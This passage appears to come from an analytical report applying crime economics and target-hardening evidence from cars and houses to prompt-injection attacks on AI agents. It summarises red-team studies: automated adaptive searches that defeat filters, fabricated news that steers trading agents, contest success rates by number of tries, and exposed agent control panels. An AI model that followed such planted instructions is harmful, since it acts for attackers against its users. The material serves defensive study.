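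An attack also has to pay better than the attacker's alternatives. Florêncio and Herley mention a clever attack that let criminals use stolen European bank cards without knowing the PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards that had no PIN.

Deployers can take reassurance from this argument only if attackers can't tell which targets are weak. Attackers may well leave alone a company whose custom-built agent has an unusual flaw, since finding that flaw could cost more than it brings in. An OpenClaw control panel on the public internet lacks this protection because anyone can find it with a simple search.

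Agents also vary less than passwords, because many deployers use the same models and default settings. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calculates how much variety can help. In one of his examples, a profit-seeking attacker who can exploit a single common weakness goes after 34% of the vulnerable people. If the same people are divided among 20 different weaknesses, the figure falls to about 2%, because each weakness is so rare that looking for its victims costs too much.

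The claim that an attack doesn't pay can go out of date. Florêncio and Herley also discussed thieves who try stolen passwords on other sites, and guessed that 1,000 Facebook passwords would give a thief only a one-in-ten chance of getting into a single bank account. Overson's *cost vs value*, a set of undated conference slides, reports that 100,000 login attempts with ready-made tools cost less than $200, and that between 0.2% and 2% succeeded. Each account therefore cost $0.10 to $1 to break into, and was worth anything from a couple of dollars to more than $150. Overson's list of targets includes airlines, shops and streaming services as well as a few banks. With these figures, Florêncio and Herley's method shows that the attack does pay.

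### Targeted attacks and false leads

An attacker who works on victims one by one can reach far fewer people than a mass attacker can for the same money. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares the two using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost about $2,800. For that amount, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim, with that time valued at the US minimum wage, could attack just 386 people.

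Personal attention improves the odds. In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing message and 72% for a personalised one. But a 4.5-fold improvement can't make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. The targeted attacker has to find victims worth much more than average, which is possible only if a few people hold most of the value and outsiders can tell who they are. Mass attackers don't need to choose. Each extra victim costs them so little that they "attack everyone as often as possible," as Herley put it in a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

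Deployers may reveal more about an agent's value than they realise. A shop that advertises instant refunds of up to $500 from its AI assistant tells attackers how much they could gain. Researching a target can also take little effort, as it did for the GitHub attackers who read public setup files.

Even a careful attacker will waste effort on people who never pay. In his paper on Nigerian scams, Herley treats this as the attacker's main difficulty. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, and most people who reply eventually realise it is a scam. He suggests that scammers tell an absurd story on purpose to put off everyone except the most gullible, so they spend less time on people who won't pay.

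He also gives a break-even rule. If *G* is the net gain from a good target and *C* is the cost of a failed attack, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of good targets is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in 100 is a good target, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

Bad luck can ruin an attacker even when attacks are profitable on average. If one try in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 36.8% chance that the first 1,000 tries will all fail. An attacker who pays $20 a try would then have lost $20,000 and couldn't tell whether to keep going or give up. Herley proposes making this problem worse for attackers with decoys, such as fake bank accounts that look promising and waste their time.

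This argument is weaker for attacks on agents than for email scams. A scammer may lose days to a false lead, but an agent answers in seconds, and someone who plants text on a web page uses no extra time or money when another agent reads it. Herley accepts that attacking everyone makes sense when failed attempts take no time or money. False leads should still limit attacks that need manual work for each victim, including turning stolen access into money, but how much they protect depends on whether attackers can automate that work.

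### Language models and targeted extortion

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models can do much of this work. Their formula for the value of an attack resembles the one above but omits the penalty. They multiply the profit from each victim by the number of victims, then subtract the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. Before language models, criminals could attack a few people in depth or many people crudely. Ransomware attackers make the same threat to everyone because reading each victim's messages to find something more damaging would take too long.

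Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could do the reading, using about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. The emails have been public since the early 2000s. The first test was to find passwords. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, and nearly a third of its results were wrong. A language model found more than 600 and was right over 95% of the time. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so the model was worth using only if an attacker could make more than about $0.40 from a password.

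They then gave a stronger model each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. The model worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, by comparing his messages to her with his messages to his wife about groceries and errands. A blackmailer could use that, but only one of the models could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If the affair was the only usable secret, the blackmailer would have spent all that money on one victim, who might refuse to pay.

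Some of their other tests were closer to profitable. In one, a model used a bank's website to send $500 to a chosen account, at a cost of about $3. The break-in was simulated, and the bank would normally have asked the customer to confirm the payment on another device. Another test, of 200 browser extensions, cost $270 and found three serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues judged that this wasn't yet worthwhile for a criminal because so few people used each extension.

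These are all early-2025 prices, and Carlini and colleagues expected them to fall. They had already seen a small model beat the original GPT-4 at finding passwords for less than a hundredth of the price. A similar fall would cut the cost of the blackmail search from several thousand dollars to a few tens of dollars. An attacker could then make a profit even if the search found only one victim in 150 people.

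The study didn't try to extort anyone, so it doesn't show how many victims would pay, but it does give deployers a reason to reconsider which agents are valuable targets. An assistant with access to years of ordinary email used to be a poor target because a person would have had to read it all.

### A cheap attack on trading agents

Wang and Saxena's experiment on trading agents includes a table of an attack's costs and possible returns. The attacker can only post on public sites such as X and Reddit, where an agent might pick up the post as news. Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, and tested it on about 10,000 decisions. The agent was meant to act on news, and fabricated news changed its decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions.

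| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and posting one false item | Negligible | Estimate |
| Generating the text with a model | Under $0.01 | Estimate |
| Reaching another agent that reads the same feed | $0 | Follows from the method |
| Trades forced on each agent | About $16,000 | Measured in a simulation on past prices |
| Effect of one agent's trades on the price it gets | $5–20 | Estimate |
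| Profit from trading ahead of *N* agents | *N* × $10 | Estimate |

The attack costs almost nothing and often works, but Wang and Saxena's attacker would earn nothing from it. The $16,000 is the value of the shares that the agent trades, not the attacker's reward, and it reflects the $20,000 that the simulation gave each agent to trade with. To profit, the attacker would have to buy or sell before the agents do, which requires money, a brokerage account and speed, and this attacker has none of them.

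An attacker who did have them would make perhaps $10 per agent, so 1,000 agents reading the same feed would be worth about $10,000. Wang and Saxena don't know how many agents share a feed. Their attacker would also have to put a little effort into writing a new post for each company, because a post written about one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time.

The victims didn't always lose money. A sustained campaign that pushed agents to buy left them $1,309 better off on average because prices were rising, though it also exposed them to larger temporary losses. A campaign that pushed them to sell cost them $309 on average. A deployer who looked only at the agent's profits might not notice that someone else was choosing its trades.

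### Amusement, status and revenge

Everything so far assumes attackers want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude people motivated by curiosity, revenge or fame, and Carlini and colleagues also leave out non-financial attacks. Herley says finding out which targets are most at risk from such attacks would be an interesting research question. This is a serious gap for anyone deploying an agent, because much of the hostile text on the web has nothing to do with money.

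The formula can accommodate these people if *R* includes enjoyment or satisfaction. However, a deployer cannot estimate that enjoyment, and can explain any attack afterwards by assuming the attacker enjoyed it enough. The cost term can also be wrong. A prankster may enjoy the attempts themselves, which makes *c* negative. Lowering the success rate from 5% to 0.5% might then make trying more interesting, and the prankster is more likely to stop out of boredom than because of the time another attempt takes.

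Attackers who want status may value different rewards from those who want money. Someone who persuades a shop's agent to promise a car for $1 can share a screenshot of the promise even if the shop refuses to honor it, so a limit on refunds doesn't remove that reward.

The argument about averages is weaker when the attacker wants revenge. A former employee needs only an attack that works on this company, whether or not it would be profitable across a million others. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that someone with a single target will choose whichever attack offers the best chance of success for its cost. The target is then only as safe as its weakest point, and this person could exploit an unusual flaw that mass attackers would never look for.

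Herley discusses an attack that his model would not have predicted. Attackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, taking over his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account. Herley thinks Honan was almost certainly wrong about this, because anyone who tried to make money from what the attackers had achieved would have been disappointed. Herley is probably right about the money, but Honan still lost his data.

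### Attackers who misjudge their odds

The formula also assumes that attackers roughly know their chances, which Herley doubts. Published estimates of criminals' earnings are often little better than guesses, and rivals have no reason to share their results, so an attacker mostly has to learn by trial and error.

His paper on Nigerian scams gives an example of how much overconfidence can reduce an attacker's return. The attacker believes that one person in 1,000 is a good target, when the real figure is one in 10,000. He expects a success to bring in 100 times the cost of an attack, but it brings in only 20 times. He also thinks he can tell good targets from bad ones 99% of the time, but he manages only 90%. Together, these mistakes reduce his return to about 1/6,900 of what he expected.

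Herley takes this as evidence that optimism is severely punished, but an optimistic attacker may still harm people before he discovers his mistake. In the invented refund example, suppose the opportunist believes that 5% of tries work when the true figure is 0.5%. Twenty failures in a row wouldn't prove much, since that would happen 36% of the time even if he were right. After 100 straight failures the mistake would be obvious, because that would happen less than 1% of the time if he were right. But if the tries are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 tries would succeed at the true rate.

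Attackers can also be too pessimistic and leave alone an agent that is easy to attack because they assume it is well defended. A deployer who benefits from this cannot know how long it will last, since one widely shared report of a successful attack could correct that assumption.

In both cases attackers respond to what they believe the odds are, which may be very different from the real odds. A deployer who cuts the true success rate from 5% to 0.5% immediately stops most of the attacks that would have succeeded, but the number of attempts may not fall until enough attackers have failed or heard that others did.

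## What locks and immobilisers show about target hardening

A security measure can make attacks fail without deterring attackers from trying. Researchers can separate these two effects for car theft and burglary, because failed attempts leave broken windows and damaged doors that victims report. Most of the measures studied are forms of target hardening, which makes a target physically or technically harder to attack.

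### Locks, alarms and stickers

A deadlock hardens a door because a burglar needs more time or force to get through it. An alarm detects burglars without strengthening the door, so it helps only if someone responds or the burglar fears that they will. A dummy alarm box detects nothing and works only on burglars who believe it is real. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a "monitored for fraud" notice when nobody is monitoring.

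Many households use several kinds of protection. Thompson, Tseloni and Tilley (2018), in *Which security devices reduce burglary?*, distinguish locks, which restrict access, from lights, which make a house look occupied or a burglar easier to see. Counting a home's devices doesn't show which of these effects reduced burglary.

### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

An engine immobiliser electronically stops a car from starting without its key. *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports that immobilisers were standard on only 17% of Hyundai and Kia's 2011 models, compared with 92% of other brands' models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people posted social media videos showing how to steal the cars without immobilisers. By the second half of 2023, theft claims for the two brands were more than 11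 times as frequent as in the first half of 2020.

In February 2023 the companies began offering a software upgrade for about two dozen models made between 2011 and 2022. Once active, it allowed the car to start only with the key in the ignition. Upgraded cars also carried a window sticker to warn thieves.

The best evidence on the upgrade is *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a non-profit that analyses American insurance claims. The carmakers supplied the identification numbers of eligible cars and the dates of any upgrades, so the same car could count as unprotected before its upgrade and protected afterwards. The institute compared claims for protected and unprotected cars in 2023 and 2024 using a Poisson regression, which models how often events occur. It adjusted for the car's model and age, the state, the local density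 of vehicles, the month, the driver's age, sex and marital status, and details of the insurance policy.

The regression coefficient for Hyundai theft claims was −0.6175. Since *e*^(−0.6175) is about 0.54, upgraded Hyundais had 46% fewer theft claims than similar Hyundais without the upgrade. The reduction for both brands combined was also 46%. The table compares these results with earlier ones that covered only 2023.

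| Claims on upgraded cars, relative to eligible cars without the upgrade | 2023 only | 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All theft, including parts and contents | 53% lower | 46% lower |
| Theft of the whole car | 64% lower | 52% lower |
| Vandalism | 61% higher | 50% higher |

The institute thinks thieves probably broke into upgraded cars by mistake, vandalised them and left without them. The same break-in on an unprotected car would often have led to a theft claim instead. The increase in vandalism therefore suggests that many thieves missed or ignored the sticker, not that the upgrade attracted more of them. Some may also have taken belongings when they couldn't start the car, which would help explain why whole-car theft fell further than theft in general.

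Owners chose whether to get the upgrade, and the regression can't fully adjust for that. The 46% figure would overstate the upgrade's effect if careful owners were quicker to get it, and understate the effect if owners on high-theft streets were quicker.

### Fewer thefts of unprotected cars

Theft claims also fell for cars without the upgrade. Across all eligible cars, the rate in December 2024 was about 70% below its mid-2023 peak. The upgrade's direct protection can explain only a small part of this drop, because only about 41% of the eligible Hyundais and 40% of the Kias in the institute's records had it by then. A 46% reduction in thefts of 41% of cars would cut total thefts by only 19% if nothing else changed.

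The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that thieves lost interest in both brands as the upgrade spread and more people heard about it. When crime also falls among targets that a measure didn't cover, criminologists call it a diffusion of benefits. That is plausible here, because a thief who had wasted time on one upgraded Hyundai might avoid the next one without checking for a sticker. A general decline in car theft is a less likely explanation, since the claim rate across all manufacturers stayed fairly level. But social media crazes also fade, and the study had no comparable group of Hyundais and Kias in a place where the upgrade was unavailable, so it can't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

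### Owners who didn't upgrade or used the wrong lock

The carmakers reported higher uptake, about 60% by July 2024. The institute's lower figure may partly reflect cars that were no longer on the road. When the institute counted only cars with insurance records in December 2024, uptake among Hyundais ranged by location from 42% (in Wyoming) to 73%. That still left many cars unprotected almost two years after the upgrade became available.

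The upgraded software blocked the engine only if the driver locked the doors with the key fob, and IIHS notes that many people habitually use the switch on the door instead. The 46% is therefore an average over drivers who activated the protection and drivers who didn't, and the software may have worked considerably better for those who did.

About a fifth of the affected cars couldn't take the software. In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia settled with 36 attorneys general over the thefts (Bloomberg Law, *Kia, Hyundai Reach Settlement With State AGs Over Car Theft Wave*, 2025). According to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, the states alleged that thieves could easily bypass the software and had done so, while the companies maintained that it blocked the method in the videos. Both could be true if the software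 blocked that method but left another easy one open.

The settlement requires immobilisers or equivalent technology in future cars and offers a metal ignition lock protector for all affected cars. Owners have one year from receiving a notice to book the work at a dealership (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025), so this second fix also depends on millions of people making an appointment.

### Compulsory immobilisers in Europe

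From October 1998, the European Union required every new car sold there to have an immobiliser that switched on when the driver took out the key, so owners no longer decided whether to have one. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimated that the device reduced car theft in the Netherlands by 40%, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Each immobiliser cost 50 euros, and one theft was averted for every 34 cars fitted, so preventing a theft cost about 1,700 euros.

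An earlier working paper, *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013), describes the method in detail. Van Ours and Vollaard used theft records for 24 car models, covering 1995 to 2008, but had to estimate how many cars of each age were on the road before 2002. Manufacturers made immobilisers standard at different times between 1995 and 1998, so some cars of the same model had one and others didn't. The comparison adjusted for the car's age, its year of manufacture and the year of the theft. Some older cars already had an immobiliser as an optional extra, which probably made the measured effect too small.

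The working paper's coefficients imply that thieves took cars with immobilisers about half as often as comparable cars without them. Part of this gap came from a rise of about 30% in thefts of unprotected cars, although that estimate is imprecise. Dutch number plates are a good guide to a car's age, so a thief who knew about the new rule could look for an older car.

Immobilisers reduced theft most for cheap cars. Thefts fell by about half in the two cheapest classes and by less than 30% in the middle two. For executive cars, such as the larger Mercedes and BMW models, the estimated fall was 15%, which is too uncertain to rule out no effect. This fits the view of police investigators, who thought immobilisers mainly put off people who wanted a joyride or a way home after a night out, and had less effect on professionals who stole cars to sell.

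This is some of the most direct evidence that hardening works better against opportunists than against experts. However, the records cover cars, not thieves, so the link to skill rests on the investigators' impressions. Expensive cars were also more likely to have had an immobiliser before the rule, which could exaggerate the difference. Even so, the device seems to have helped least where thieves had most to gain, since executive cars had been at about four times the theft risk of the cheapest ones.

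For about ten years, thieves had no easy electronic way to bypass the immobiliser. They could steal the key from a jacket in a restaurant or the owner's home, or take the car away on a truck, but apparently only a minority did. Then some learned to reprogram the car's electronics, which takes preparation and technical knowledge that a casual thief usually lacks. Van Ours and Vollaard warn that putting the same device in every car encourages thieves to concentrate on defeating it.

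### Locks and lights on houses

Since 1999, Dutch regulators have also required builders to fit new homes with certified burglar-resistant doors, windows and locks. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?*, used survey answers from 9,784 people in homes completed from 1993 onwards. They found that the rule reduced burglary by 26%, from about 1.1% of homes a year to 0.8%.

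The share of households reporting a completed or attempted burglary over two years hardly changed, at 4.3% in the earlier homes and 4.1% in the later ones. Burglars apparently tried about as often but failed more, much like the thieves who damaged upgraded Hyundais. Stronger window frames are hard to recognise from the street, so many burglars probably discovered them only after they had started.

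Hidden security can also protect people who don't have it. Vollaard and van Ours cite research on radio transmitters that help police find stolen cars. When thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter, cars without one were protected too. In Mexico, Ford advertised which of its models had the transmitter, and thieves stole more of the cars without it. With the Dutch homes, Vollaard and van Ours found no clear shift to burgling older houses, stealing bicycles or stealing from cars.

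Their burglary estimate is less certain than the immobiliser result. When they compared only homes built within a few years of the change, the estimates stayed broadly similar but became too imprecise to rule out no effect. They also could not cleanly separate the effect of the rule from that of a home's age. The work cost about 430 euros a home, only slightly less than its estimated benefits of 460 euros over 75 years.

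*The effectiveness of burglary security devices* (Tseloni, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) compared combinations of devices using national crime survey data for England and Wales from 2008 to 2012. Households with no devices made up 4.9% of the sample but 36.6% of burgled households, a ratio of about 7.5. For households with only window locks and strong door locks, the ratio was 0.59. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a protection factor of about 12.5.

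| Devices in the home | Protection factor against burglary with entry |
|---|---|
| Burglar alarm only | 0.9, slightly worse than nothing |
| Strong door locks only | 2.8 |
| Automatic outside lights only | 3 |
| Window locks and strong door locks | 12.5 |
| Both kinds of lock and outside lights | 34 |
| Both kinds of lock, outside lights and indoor lights | 49 |

The factors for the four devices in the last row add up to only about 16 when the devices are used separately, so combining them seems to protect households far more than that sum would suggest. But extra devices didn't always help, and the average factor for combinations of five devices was only slightly higher than for combinations of three.

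These factors are far too large to attribute to the devices alone. The comparison didn't adjust for income or neighbourhood, and the few households with no security at all may differ from others in many ways. The factor of 49 depends on only 14 burgled households. The survey asked whether people had a device, not whether they used it. Alarms may look bad partly because people bought them after an earlier burglary and remained at higher risk.

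Better evidence comes from how burglars got in. *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) found that forced-entry burglaries fell by 77% between 1993 and 2006/07, from 31 to 7 per 1,000 households. Burglaries through open or unlocked doors and windows stayed at 7 per 1,000. If people had simply become less willing to burgle, both should have fallen. Other changes, such as double glazing and better street design, may have contributed, and the survey couldn't separate their effects from those of the security devices it listed. Attempted burglaries began to decline only in 1997, four years after completed ones.

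### When hardening worked

Hardening worked best when owners didn't have to do anything. Twenty years after immobilisers came on the market, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, compared with about a third of American cars. Research cited by Vollaard and van Ours found that publicity campaigns and subsidies have done little to persuade people to protect their homes. For deployers, this favours protections that are on by default. These can still fail if owners remove them, as happened with the OpenClaw control panels that ended up on the public internet.

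The successful measures also blocked the easiest method of attack. Immobilisers stopped hot-wiring, which had been a common way to steal cars, and most thieves didn't adopt the slower alternatives. Better locks, by contrast, didn't stop thieves from entering through doors left unlocked.

Finally, the protection has to withstand simple tricks. Immobilisers in Europe remained effective for about a decade because getting round them took a stolen key, a truck or specialist knowledge. If the states' allegations about Hyundai and Kia's software were right, thieves needed much less to get round it. No study has tested these conditions separately. They come from comparing a few measures that also differed in country, period and type of crime.

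### Where agents differ from cars and houses

Partly reducing an attacker's success rate is less valuable for agents than for cars, because attempts on agents are easier to repeat. A failed message takes a few seconds and can be sent from anywhere, while a failed car thief has spent time in a public place beside a broken window. If a defence cuts the success rate by 46%, an attacker who makes 1.85 times as many attempts across many agents can expect as many successes as before. That increase is easy with a script, but a car thief would struggle to nearly double the number of break-ins.

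Strong door locks work partly by keeping burglars outside longer, where a neighbour might see them. Attackers who work remotely can be anonymous and in another country, so they have much less reason to fear arrest. Making them spend an extra hour attacking an agent adds little to their risk unless someone is watching the logs.

The Hyundai and Kia case resembles attacks on agents more closely than burglary does. Nearly 6.5 million eligible cars shared a weakness, and videos taught people to exploit it. But a thief could steal only one car at a time, while attack text that works on a popular model may work the same day on many agents that use it. Attackers can also practise privately on their own copy of an agent. A defence that every deployer shares may therefore stay effective for much less than the ten years that immobilisers did.

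The evidence from cars applies more directly to firm limits on what an agent can access than to training its model to resist attacks, because attackers can't use words to bypass an immobiliser's key check, as they sometimes can with a model's training.

Shared software gives defenders a large advantage, because a company that runs an agent for thousands of customers can protect all of them at once by changing the agent's permissions centrally. Hyundai and Kia had to upgrade cars one by one, and under the European rule it took about 25 years for nearly all the older cars to leave the road. But an assistant that runs on its owner's computer may depend on the owner to install the fix.

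## Making an agent harder to attack

A deployer can harden an agent by choosing a model that is less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, or by making the agent harder for attackers to reach. Researchers have tested model choice far more thoroughly, with discouraging results against experts and rather better results against people who copy an attack from the internet.

### Trained resistance and input filters

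Developers train a model to resist injection by showing it hostile text inside documents and rewarding it for continuing the user's task. An input filter is usually a second, smaller model that checks incoming material and blocks anything resembling a known attack. Other defences change how the agent presents outside text to the model, for instance by repeating the user's request after that text.

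*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences. Most had blocked almost all attacks in their creators' own tests, which used fixed sets of known attacks or weak automated ones. In the paper's tests, attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Their main attack on agents was an automated search. One language model wrote a candidate text, the target agent read it, and another model scored the result from 1 to 10. The first model then used the score and the agent's output to revise the text, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs involving email, travel and workplace chat. The table gives the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "copied attack" is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

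| Defence | Copied attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median tries in successful searches | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
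| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard stopped attackers who had only a single copied text, but an expert running the search could still get through with about 33 more automated tries, which cost very little. With PIGuard in place, the agent also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks for legitimate users. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary work or the copied attack.

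Training seemed to offer a better trade-off. MetaSecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model with extra training against injection. The copied attack worked on the original model 35% of the time and on MetaSecAlign 5% of the time, and ordinary task completion rose from 57% to 73%. The search still succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, although the median number of tries rose from 14 to 37. The copied attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

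Defences can also slow an agent down or make it more expensive. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that some tripled the running cost. They also think common benchmarks understate the harm to users, because the user's request in these tests usually contains everything the agent needs. A real coding agent may have to follow directions in a project's setup file, and a defence that ignores all directions in documents would stop it.

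Some filters don't have to judge whether a text is malicious. Removing hidden comments, for example, works regardless of how the attacker words them, and it stopped all the replayed GitHub attacks. But it also disrupts the many projects that use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents, and an attacker can still put instructions in visible text.

### What the gap between static and adaptive results measures

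No experiment has directly tested whether these defences make opportunists give up. The closest available measure is the gap between a defence's results against static attacks, which represent a person who copies, and its results against adaptive attacks, which represent an expert who studies the defence. Static attacks succeeded against PIGuard 0% of the time and adaptive attacks 71% of the time, so by this measure it protects almost entirely against opportunists. Nasr and colleagues similarly call filters in general "useful—but limited" because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

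*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reports the same gap between static and adaptive attacks on agents built with two small open models. The researchers tested seven defences and recorded the most successful static and adaptive attack on each. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.5 points, so the average gap across the two models was 15.8 points.

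This gap is much smaller than the one Nasr et al. found, partly because static attacks did better against these small models. Even so, it may be an overestimate, because He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

They also built a defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether its next step follows from the user's request instead of whether a document looks suspicious. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. That is better evidence than the 12 earlier defences had when they were new, but RETA's developers also chose the attacks.

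Jailbreaks show the same pattern on recent large models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to obtain harmful answers from the two models. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that revised the request after each refusal.

Still, the gap is between kinds of attack, which correspond only loosely to kinds of attacker. An opportunist may have copied an attack much better than the template in a benchmark. Adapting an attack doesn't always take expertise either, as the customer who rewords a refund request shows. The search needed a median of only 13 tries against undefended Gemini, and a stubborn amateur could make that many in an afternoon, although probably with worse guesses. Nasr and colleagues believe a defence should withstand the strongest attacker, so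 they studied whether each defence could be broken at all and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break.

The software in these tests also makes 800 tries because someone set it to, so its results don't measure when a person would get bored and leave.

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Together the participants beat every challenge, but that result describes the group better than it describes a typical member. On 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, at least one person succeeded each time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

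Most individual submissions failed. With PromptGuard, Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, between 0.2% and 1.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. Although the participants had mixed ability, these rates are a poor estimate of how ordinary attackers would do, because the results are erratic. MELON cut the success rate against one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%, while PromptGuard appeared to raise it against another from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, and participants may have reused what they learned on the undefended version of the same task. They were also competing for money, so they had reason to continue after an opportunist would have stopped.

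### Success rates by number of tries

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report by the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and others, describes a larger contest held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

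The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one try, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the 44 tasks. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models, and by 100 tries most models had broken their rules in nearly every task. Nobody revised the attacks during the replay, so they were strictly static. A person with no skill but a collection of experts' attacks could therefore have done far more in 2025 than the low static rates in most defence papers suggest.

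Those curves are now out of date, at least for the best-defended models. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic stopped using the benchmark based on that contest because its Claude models had nearly saturated it. Anthropic developed the replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios.

The table below shows Anthropic's published results by number of tries. The late-2025 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat, and the rest are from TechFeed.

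| Model | Test | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding agent | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Replacement benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
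| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Replacement benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |

Only the last two rows use the same test, so only they show progress directly. The two rows for Opus 4.6 show how much an agent's vulnerability depends on its job. Added safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%, so an attacker was still more likely than not to succeed against the screen-operating agent within 200 tries.

If repeated tries were independent, a 4.7% chance of success per try would give a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, but the measured figure was 63%. Apparently, some scenarios resisted almost every attack and others failed quickly. The average therefore greatly understates the danger to a deployer whose agent resembles the weak scenarios.

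If each try has a 0.2% chance of success, the opportunist in the hypothetical refund example would spend about $167 worth of time to get a $50 credit. But if 10,000 agents read instructions planted on a web page and 0.2% of them complied, the attacker would control 20 agents.

Browser agents have improved even more. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios using Anthropic's browser software. Even if those scenarios were representative, a true attack success rate of about 2% could still produce this result.

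Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) attributes this weakness to text that users paste in themselves. The model may therefore be easier to attack when an employee pastes a stranger's email into the chat window than when it opens the email itself.

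Cheaper models are catching up with more expensive ones at ignoring hidden commands. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, built for quick and repetitive work, is much better at this than its predecessor. This matters because many deployers choose small models to save money.

Comparable figures for OpenAI and Google are scarce. In February 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer that publishes such numbers. In Gray Swan's late-2025 test, attacks on rival models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded up to 92% of the time, but both companies have released newer models since.

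### Agents left open to the internet

Training an agent to resist manipulative text doesn't protect it if a stranger can open its control panel and type instructions. OpenClaw became the standard example in early 2026. Censys counted about 1,000 visible installations in late January and more than 21,000 less than a week later. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* notes that scans for a weakness normally find most cases on the first day and fewer later, but the OpenClaw count kept rising as more people installed the software. In one set of SecurityScorecard figures, reported in Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, 12,812 installations had flaws that would let an attacker take over the whole machine.

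Sources disagree about whether the default settings were to blame. Censys found that OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default, while Bitdefender, a security company, reported that it accepted connections from anywhere. The default may have depended on where the agent ran. According to OpenClaw's documentation, which describes a later version, the agent accepts only local connections on an ordinary computer, but accepts outside ones inside a container, a sealed package often used to run software on rented servers, so that the container's networking can function.

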